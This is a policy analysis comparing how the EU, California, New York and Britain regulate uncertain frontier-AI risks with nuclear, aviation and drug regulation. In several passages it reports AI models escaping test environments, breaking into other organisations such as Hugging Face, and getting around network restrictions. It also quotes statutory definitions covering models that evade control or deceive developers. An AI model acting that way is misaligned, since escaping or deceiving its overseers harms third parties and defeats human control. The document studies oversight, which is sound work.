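The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to models, require safeguards, fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office prefers to start with informal talks and will use these powers if they are not enough. Its resources are small for the job. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models.

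The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One required more than 30 companies to explain why they had not published summaries of their training data. The other went to developers the Commission has not named and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on sale. When evidence is unclear, the office therefore first demands more, and if the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that by September the Commission was building its own secure environments for such tests.

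In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had left test environments and broken into other organisations. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these cases, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. On this reading, the Act would not require developers to prevent a model from escaping during testing.

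The Commission may also be considering a broader reading. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* (4 December) cites people familiar with the matter who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research and who expected formal proceedings in December or January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers. If the broader reading fails, the Act will place few constraints on models that only their developers use, even though the most informative incidents have involved such models.

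### "Foreseeable and material" in California and New York

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident. The outcomes are death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and more than $1 billion in property damage. The model also has to have done one of three things:

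- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The law defines neither "foreseeable" nor "material". AI-assisted biological attacks can be called foreseeable even though their probability is unknown, because developers have described them in their own frameworks for years. It is harder to decide whether they are material, because if the word means "likely enough", nobody can say whether a risk with no accepted probability qualifies.

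In securities cases, American courts judge whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability against its size. If they read SB 53 the same way, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths (100 expected deaths) would probably be material, while the same chance of a $1 billion loss ($100,000 expected) might not be. This reading would cover severe but unlikely risks, but it would not help much with an estimate as wide as Anthropic's for novel weapons.

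SB 53 requires a company to keep the promises in its own safety framework, but does not forbid releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. If the framework requires safeguards whenever the company "cannot rule out" a capability, the company is legally required to apply them even when it is unsure. A company that is unsure may not have to do anything if its framework requires safeguards only for models that "significantly help" an attacker. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex depended on how such wording is read, since OpenAI's defence was that its own wording was ambiguous.

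The law gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a precise promise is easier to break. They can also weaken a promise if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that mistakenly rates a risk "very low" does not break the law if it gave the rating in good faith and the rating was reasonable at the time, so the law does not test whether the rating was right.

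New York's law is nearly identical. It has the same definition of catastrophic risk and requires the same frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

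Both states considered stronger rules. The version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 barred a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, 2025). A court would have had to decide how much unquantified risk is unreasonable. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the earlier New York bill covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, so it would not have covered an unlikely catastrophe, however severe. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 required annual outside audits from 2030 (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee), but the final law requires a company only to describe how it uses outside assessors.

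### Federal bills

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed an equivalent of these laws. A year earlier, President Trump had signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). No such standard has replaced the state laws.

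The most restrictive federal proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent systems and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. A regulator would need to show only that a system had a listed trait, not that it was likely to cause harm. The bill may therefore ban harmless systems. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), in the magazine Reason, argued that the bill would cover AI already in use.

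### Britain's tests and its cutoff

Britain's AI Security Institute has some of the best evidence about what leading models can do, but it is a research body with no power to license them. Developers give it access by agreement, and they do not have to hold a model back if the institute finds something worrying. They can still fix the problems it finds, and ministers can take its findings into account when they plan for emergencies.

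Those plans draw on a national risk assessment, which leaves out risks more than two years away and risks assessed as less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. These cutoffs are a workable way for a government to limit what it prepares for when the risks are floods or industrial accidents, because it can use past records to estimate how likely they are.

A risk with a very uncertain probability may fall on either side of the threshold. Anthropic's range for the risk from novel weapons works out at roughly 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 a year, though these figures are not specific to Britain. An official who used the lowest figure would leave the risk out, while one who used any figure above 1 in 100,000 would include it.

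The cutoff cannot be applied to a risk that nobody can rate. Because a list of rated risks has no place for an unrated one, officials will probably leave it out, as though they had found it very unlikely. The government could reverse this default by keeping a serious risk on the list until assessors had grounds to put its probability below 1 in 100,000. It would then need another filter, such as Gardiner's condition that the threat be realistic, to avoid listing every imaginable disaster.

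The cutoff also ignores severity. It excludes a 1 in 200,000 yearly chance of 10 million deaths, which means 50 expected deaths a year, but includes a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths, which means one. The two-year horizon is also a problem for AI. If experts expect a dangerous capability in three years, officials would not count it until next year, which leaves little time to run a trial like the one with 153 novices and act on the result.

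### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written for governments by a group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, a sudden advance may leave society unprepared, perhaps with no time to respond.

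People who want evidence before regulation can cite the first epidemic panel, which expected far more risk once AI matched expert virologists. A law based on that test might have restricted useful models for little gain, since the later laboratory trial found no significant benefit for novices. In 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill, he similarly objected that it was not informed by an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

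*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong proof favours inaction. It points out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. It also argues that the available evidence is biased, because harms that are measurable and have happened before are easier to study, and because AI companies hold much of the relevant data and choose what to release. A government that waits for proof of an unprecedented harm may therefore be waiting for evidence nobody can produce.

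Casper and colleagues want governments to start by requiring developers to help produce the evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules, including model registration, outside risk assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Their argument does not show that governments should restrict models now.

How long governments can afford to wait depends on how fast the harm could arrive. In an invented case, a rule costs 1 a year. If the danger is real, the rule prevents a disaster that would cost 100 and would otherwise have a 10 percent chance of happening each year. Waiting a year for conclusive evidence saves 1 and, if *p* is the probability that the danger is real, risks an expected loss of

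*p* × 0.1 × 100 = 10*p*

Waiting is worthwhile if the probability that the danger is real is below 10 percent. If a real danger had only a 1 percent chance of causing the disaster each year, waiting would be worthwhile even if the danger were almost certainly real. People can therefore agree on how likely the danger is to be real and still disagree about waiting. Reporting rules that produced the evidence in six months instead of a year would halve the expected loss from waiting.

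### Rules that produce evidence

California took much of this middle course. After the veto, Newsom convened experts who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53 was an attempt to put their advice into law, as the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains.

The EU has the strongest requirements for outside testing. Unless an exemption applies, signatories of the Code must have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release. They must give the evaluators adequate access, including, where appropriate, to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, which is longer than some companies leave between finishing a model and releasing it. A developer that searches early and still finds no qualified evaluator can proceed without one, but must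 count the missing test as additional uncertainty. The AI Office receives the developer's full report, with redactions only where national security law requires them, while the public may get only a summary.

Incident reports can eventually give regulators what Knight said was missing under uncertainty, a group of similar cases to count. The deadlines differ, and so does how sure a developer has to be before it must report:

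| | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | When the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, which it must report even if it only suspects with reasonable likelihood that the model was a cause |
| California | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident |
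| New York | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has happened, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief that one has |

Both states also require a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. In California and New York, an incident generally has to involve death, injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophe. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in caused no deaths and probably did not meet the definition. The Code requires developers to report a serious cyberattack within five days even if nobody is hurt, though the research exemption may complicate that too.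 Developers must also include patterns in near misses that seem connected to an incident.

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Under a narrow definition of an incident, the office could truthfully report none in a year when models repeatedly escaped their test environments, and readers could take that as a sign of safety.

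More evidence can settle a decision only if someone has said in advance which evidence would change it. Signatories of the EU Code must do this in part. Their reports must state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model would no longer hold, and they must update the report if one of those conditions arises. California's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers, but no number of incident reports obliges the state to restrict a model.

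## How decisions on measured risks compare

None of these laws sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, but regulators in older fields use such figures. American nuclear regulators aim for no more than one damaged reactor core in 10,000 reactor-years. American aviation rules allow each kind of catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. Medicines regulators have no fixed limit, but they base their decisions on measured rates of benefit and harm.

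### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986. Under one of them, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a neighbour's risk of dying in an accident. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of accidental death each year, so the goal allowed reactors to add about 5 in 10 million. Chilk (1990) wrote for the commission in *SECY-89-102* that it had wanted to define an acceptable level of risk and so increase public confidence. The goal therefore came from a judgement about what people would accept rather than from a record of reactor accidents.

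Nobody can observe so small a risk to one neighbour, so the NRC also has a subsidiary goal for core damage, in which the fuel overheats and starts to melt. The limit is 1 in 10,000 per year of a reactor's operation. Engineers estimate the rate with a probabilistic risk assessment, which lists the sequences of failures that could damage the core and adds them up:

core damage frequency = sum over all sequences of (frequency of the first failure × P(every safeguard against it then fails))

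Murray and colleagues' models of cyberattacks have the same form as nuclear risk models. But nuclear engineers can take many of their inputs from the maintenance records of thousands of similar pumps and valves, which fail often enough for engineers to count the failures.

The first full American assessment of reactor risk, in 1975, estimated the chance of core damage at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Reviewers concluded that it had understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania misread a small leak and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

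American power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with that one major accident. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one accident would be about 39 percent, so the record is consistent with the goal but cannot confirm it. Reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and three major accidents have wrecked five cores. At the same rate, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 32 percent, but the chance of five or more wrecked cores, if each failed independently, would be only about 5 percent. Counting accidents and counting cores give different results because one tsunami cut off the cooling of three reactors at Fukushima in 2011. An assessment that treats such failures as independent will understate the risk.

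The NRC does not treat the goal as a strict limit. One NRC document says the safety goals are for generic use, "not to make specific licensing decisions". The commission's advisers wanted to make core damage a fundamental goal. NRC (2000) records an objection that the agency's mission covers public health and the environment, while the operator is responsible for the safety of the reactor itself. Lecture notes by Kadak (2008) show how the NRC uses the figure in decisions about altering a plant. If the plant may already exceed the guideline, the NRC considers how practical it would be to reduce the risk.

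Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An AI developer could use such a band without knowing its risk to within a factor of two, but Anthropic's estimates for novel weapons are so wide that they would range from inside a band with these limits to 20 times its upper limit.

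### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the one-in-a-billion figure to British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They took severe accidents to happen about once in a million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 possible catastrophic failures of this kind and gave each an equal share:

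1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

Only the first input came from experience, and the other two were round guesses. AI developers could divide a risk limit in the same way. If society accepted a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an AI catastrophe and split it among five developers with eight pathways each, each pathway would be allowed a yearly chance of 1 in 400,000. But the British regulators started from the accident rate that passengers already accepted, and AI has no such rate.

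The FAA also gives its risk words numerical meanings, which no leading AI developer appears to do.

| Effect of the failure | Word for the highest rate allowed | Rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major, such as possible injuries and a much heavier workload for the crew | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous, such as serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
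| Catastrophic, with several deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion or less |

The limits apply to each type of failure separately. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours. A type of failure that just meets the catastrophic limit has about a 6 percent chance of ever happening in the fleet, but 100 such types would together cause about six disasters. The FAA says that its figures are not goals for the accident rate, and that aircraft have in practice been acceptably safe.

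Manufacturers cannot test whether a system meets a limit of one failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, they would need about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about a thousand years to fly that many. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts. If two independent units each fail once in 30,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. But if 1 percent of failures disable both units at once, the rate of losing both is about 300 times the limit.

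The FAA therefore does not rely on the calculation alone. Manufacturers have to assume that any single part will fail, however unlikely, and show that the aircraft survives. They also have to look for causes that could make several parts fail together, such as fire or a maintenance error. A calculated rate below one in a billion is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

These rules did not prevent two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. An automatic system that pushed the nose down relied on a single sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a fault and correct it within seconds, so it did not classify the fault as catastrophic, and the ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply. The FAA had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing's employees. After the first crash, the agency estimated that the unrepaired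 design could cause about 15 more over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

AI safety frameworks have the same weak point, because the developer's classification determines which safeguards apply, as in OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex. In response to the crashes, Congress told the FAA to make aircraft manufacturers document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly, and the 2024 guidance reflects this.

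### Medicines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medicine in the United States. Viscusi and Zeckhauser explain in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (2015) that the company must provide "substantial evidence" of safety and effectiveness. This usually means smaller trials followed by at least two final-stage trials, each with several hundred to 3,000 patients. The FDA then weighs the benefits against the risks, and accepts worse side effects in a cancer drug than in a headache pill.

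A drug trial of 3,000 people cannot rule out rare harms. It has about a 74 percent chance of including no cases of a side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000, but that side effect would harm about 100 people if a million took the drug. Regulators therefore keep monitoring medicines after approval. Of 548 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1975 to 1999, 45 later acquired its most serious type of warning and 16 left the market.

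AI developers follow a similar sequence when they give a model to selected users before the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The trial with 153 novices resembles a final-stage drug trial, except that the models were already on sale. The FDA can withhold approval while a company runs another trial, but no AI regulator has that power.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser think the FDA is too cautious about uncertain risks, since people can learn about a risk and change course. In their example, an old drug kills 5 percent of patients, while a new one is equally likely to kill 1 percent or 9 percent. Both drugs have an expected death rate of 5 percent in the first year. After that year, doctors know the new drug's death rate and can return to the old drug if it is 9 percent, so starting with the new drug lowers the expected rate in the second year to 3 percent.

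In *Ambiguity, learning opportunities and risk-neutral regulation*, Randall finds no reason to prefer ambiguity in itself. He agrees that a chance to learn can justify riskier decisions, but finds that this effect shrinks and eventually disappears as the penalty for a bad outcome grows. The argument therefore supports releasing an AI model in stages if the likely harms are small and the developer can withdraw it, but not publishing the weights of a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

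### What regulators do without a number

Nuclear regulators call their main answer to uncertainty defence in depth. Kadak's notes describe it as a reasonable balance between preventing core damage, keeping radioactivity inside the containment building, and limiting the consequences of a release. Plants need backups that work independently and differ in design, and they should not rely too heavily on procedures to make up for weaknesses in the plant. After Fukushima, the NRC also required American plants to keep portable pumps and generators ready for disasters beyond those they were designed to survive.

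AI developers also use several layers of safeguards, which help only if they do not fail together. On the platforms that Anthropic's contractors used, the biology classifiers and the company's usual review were both missing. The FAA requires a search for shared causes of failure, and a similar search might have found this gap.

The FAA exempts some emergency equipment from its probability rules because it cannot define the many ways an evacuation might unfold. Instead, it requires particular design features or reliability tests. Similarly, Anthropic's ASL-3 requires a fixed set of safeguards once the company cannot rule out a capability.

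Toxicologists usually allow for missing knowledge by taking the highest dose that causes no visible harm in animals, dividing it by 10 in case people are more sensitive than animals, and dividing by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.5. Regulators may divide further if the study was short or important data are missing. Two FDA scientists proposed the hundredfold factor in the 1950s as a rule of thumb, and later comparisons of species broadly supported it.

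Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, also want AI thresholds to include margins for uncertainty. A tenfold factor would be hard to apply to the earlier worked example. It would lower the threshold for novices' laboratory success from 15 percent to 6 percent, and no trial of a realistic size could distinguish 6 percent from the 5 percent who succeed without AI. The safety margin in the EU Code is closer to toxicologists' practice, because a developer can base its size partly on how far outsiders' results have exceeded the developer's own.

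In 1974 a group of American scientists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody had data on whether an altered bacterium could escape and spread disease. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with rules. An experiment that looked more dangerous needed a more secure laboratory and bacteria too weak to survive outside it, and the most dangerous ones had to wait. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the rules into guidelines for the researchers it funded.

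The NIH began to relax the guidelines within three years. In one test, researchers put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the DNA infected mice far less readily than the virus did. By the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval.

Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the levels used for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and its treatment of Claude Opus 4 resembles the Asilomar approach of applying protections first and investigating later. But biologists could test a bad case directly, and their subject did not change during the test. AI developers usually replace a model before a long trial of it is over.

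Gain-of-function research has been harder to settle. In some of these experiments, scientists make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease to learn which natural strains are dangerous. In October 2014 the American government paused funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. Published estimates of the chance that a laboratory accident would start a pandemic differed by a factor of more than a million. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and had a panel review risky proposals one by one, with no numerical limit on acceptable risk. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and asked for a stricter policy.

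OpenAI followed a similar pattern in 2026, pausing after the Hugging Face break-in and then reviewing research runs case by case. Unlike the government, which was deciding about other people's experiments, OpenAI was reviewing its own. The government's power came mainly from funding, so privately funded laboratories could largely avoid the pause. AI companies do not depend on research grants either.

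### The regimes side by side

| | Nuclear power (US) | Aviation (US) | Medicines (US) | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of risk | Reactor-year | Flight hour | Patient treated | None agreed |
| Tolerated level | Goal of 1 in 10,000 for core damage | 1 in a billion for each catastrophic failure | No fixed limit, but benefits must outweigh risks | No published probability |
| Who must prove what | The operator shows that the plant meets the safety rules | The manufacturer shows that no single failure is catastrophic and that combinations are extremely improbable | The company shows that the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use | In the EU the developer justifies its own view that the risk is acceptable; in California it follows its own framework |
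| Who decides | NRC | FAA | FDA | The developer |
| What unclear evidence leads to | More backups and wider margins | Assuming that the part will fail, or requiring a particular design | More trials, or no approval | Usually release with extra safeguards, sometimes a delay |

### How people price vague risks

The regimes differ in many ways besides how well they can measure a risk. Experiments can isolate that factor by presenting people with the same loss at a precise or a vague probability. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues did this in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (2011) with 80 people working for American insurers, nearly two thirds of them actuaries. Participants imagined insuring 1,000 homes against flood, hurricane or fire, with a claim of $100,000 for each damaged home. They named the lowest premium they would charge, leaving out administrative costs.

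Two risk-modelling firms advised the participants. In one version, both firms put the yearly probability of damage at 1 percent. In another, both gave a range of 0.5 to 2 percent. In a third, one firm said 0.5 percent and the other said 2 percent. Each person saw one version for each hazard.

For a one-year policy, the average premium was 25 percent higher when the firms gave a range and 30 percent higher when they disagreed. Much of this increase may come from averaging rather than ambiguity aversion. The midpoint between 0.5 and 2 percent is 1.25 percent, so an insurer who averaged the two figures would also charge 25 percent more. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this and still found an effect, but their paper gives the average expected loss as $1,125, whereas 1.25 percent of $100,000 is $1,250. The median premiums are better evidence of ambiguity aversion, because they were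 50 to 92.5 percent higher when the probability was vague.

Overall, insurers' prices did not differ by a statistically significant amount between cases where both firms gave the same range and cases where the firms disagreed. For house fires, insurers charged less when the firms disagreed. But only 20 percent of insurers who saw conflicting fire estimates agreed that both firms had done their work very well, compared with 58 percent when the estimates matched. People who hear AI experts disagree about a catastrophe may also doubt the experts.

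In *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992) asked professional actuaries to advise a computer manufacturer on the price of a warranty. The actuaries recommended considerably higher prices when the probability of a fault was vague. They did so even when a fault would affect every computer or none, although under standard theory vagueness should make no difference in that case. If one expert puts the chance at 10 percent and an equally credible one puts it at 30 percent, the insurer faces a 20 percent chance of a single large loss, just as it would if both had said 20 percent.

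Hogarth and Kunreuther suggest several practical reasons for the higher prices. Insurers fear bankruptcy. The company with the lowest estimate of a risk tends to win the customer, so it has reason to suspect that its estimate is too low. Actuaries also have to justify their prices to the colleagues who decide whether to offer cover. Actuaries sometimes multiply the price by a factor for ambiguity, but Hogarth and Kunreuther found no guidance in the actuarial literature on how large the factor should be. The EU Code has the same gap, since it requires only an "appropriate" margin.

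Insurers sometimes refuse to cover a risk. Governments became involved in insuring floods and nuclear accidents partly because private insurers were reluctant to do so. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from business policies. AI losses may be hard to estimate, and many may occur at once, because a fault in one popular model could affect thousands of customers.

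Regulators may overreact to vague risks as well. Viscusi and Hamilton (1999), in *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, studied decisions on 130 sites in Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. They found that politics and officials' biased perceptions of risk largely determined how clean each site had to be. Officials also did not distinguish between risks to people living near a site and to hypothetical future residents.

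The Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste* reports that a related study found people living on only 14 of 150 sites. At 101 of the 145 sites where cleanup would prevent any cancer, it would cost more than $100 million per case prevented.

These figures probably overstate the waste. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Superfund Debate* argues that the researchers counted mainly cancer, although the chief danger at many mining sites is nervous system damage from lead. Resources for the Future's *Cleanup Decisions Under Superfund* describes a study of 110 sites where officials balanced costs and benefits as far as the law allowed. Congress had directed them in 1986 to prefer permanent cleanups, so it was responsible for some of the apparent bias.

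Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019) also find, in *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, that imprecise estimates can make households overreact. Together, the studies suggest that people are stricter about vague risks than about measured ones unless they have strong reasons not to be.

### Where AI decisions are stricter and where they are laxer

AI developers have reacted more strictly to warning signs than the older regimes. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after one got around its network restrictions, although nobody was hurt. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after a crash killed 189 people, even though it had an estimate of how many more crashes to expect. But stopping a research run costs less than grounding a fleet and stranding its passengers.

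Developers have also been stricter than universities about biological knowledge. Anthropic's classifiers block some legitimate questions because an attacker might ask them, while universities teach much of the same material without having to show that no student will misuse it. A model can coach far more people than a teacher can, which may justify some of the difference. However, the trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit from using 2025 models.

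Developers seem to tolerate more risk than regulators do. Anthropic's range for the risk from novel weapons works out at roughly 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 a year, and the company rated it "low" and continued. The American nuclear industry's guideline for a large early release of radioactivity is 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, or about 1 in 1,000 a year for all of the country's more than 90 reactors together. Anthropic's range runs from 1/200 of that combined figure to twice it, and some of the risk would exist without Anthropic's models. But a novel biological weapon could kill millions of people, far more than any reactor accident has, and regulators normally require a lower probability for a worse harm.

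AI developers are also less strict about proof. An aircraft maker has to convince the FAA before it sells a new type of aircraft, and a drug company has to convince the FDA before it sells a new drug. AI developers, even in Europe, decide for themselves whether the evidence is good enough to release a model.

### Testing the explanations

Ambiguity aversion would explain why developers add safeguards when they cannot rule out a dangerous capability. But it would also lead them to treat the least understood dangers most strictly, and they have done nearly the opposite. Anthropic kept its promise on biology safeguards but dropped its promise to pause, which mattered most for more capable models, whose risks are even harder to estimate.

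The cost of precaution fits this pattern better, because the biology safeguards were affordable and a pause might have been far more expensive. Superfund officials could demand cleanups that cost more than $100 million per cancer case prevented, partly because polluters and taxpayers paid for them. But cost cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after paying to train it.

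Anthropic gave competition as its reason for no longer promising to pause alone. Competition also affects manufacturers' safety decisions in fields where risks are measured. Boeing rushed the development of the 737 MAX to match a new Airbus. It still needed the FAA's approval, but its shortcuts got through partly because the FAA had left so much of the checking to Boeing. Competition therefore does not explain why AI differs from aviation, though it makes a regulator more important.

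The best evidence that a regulator's power to refuse matters comes from within medicine. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one use, doctors may prescribe it for uses the FDA has never assessed. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite a 2001 survey of American doctors, which found that 73 percent of such uses had little or no scientific support. The drugs and doctors are the same as for approved uses, but no regulator has to be convinced first, so weak evidence doesn't prevent use. The comparison is imperfect because some of these patients are seriously ill and have no better option. AI developers release models under similar conditions, but their users don't have an intermediary like the doctor, who was not selling the drug.

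A regulator with the power to refuse also weighs mistakes differently. Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe a drug that saves a patient with probability *i* and kills one with probability *r*. A regulator that gives each death it causes a weight of *w* compared with a death it fails to prevent will approve the drug if

*i* > *w* × *r*

If *w*, the weight on harm relative to benefit, is 1.5, a drug that saves 15 percent of patients and kills 10 percent is exactly on the boundary between approval and rejection. Viscusi and Zeckhauser would set *w* at 1. They think the FDA acts as though it were higher because people blame the agency more for harmful drugs than for delayed ones. An AI company that received the full benefit of a release but bore only a tenth of the harm would in effect be using a *w* of 0.1.

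An AI regulator would therefore probably be stricter than the developers, but it could be too strict. Eloxatin, a cancer drug, reached American patients in 2002, after at least 29 other countries had approved it. If an AI regulator held back a useful model in the same way, it might never hear from the patients the model could have helped.
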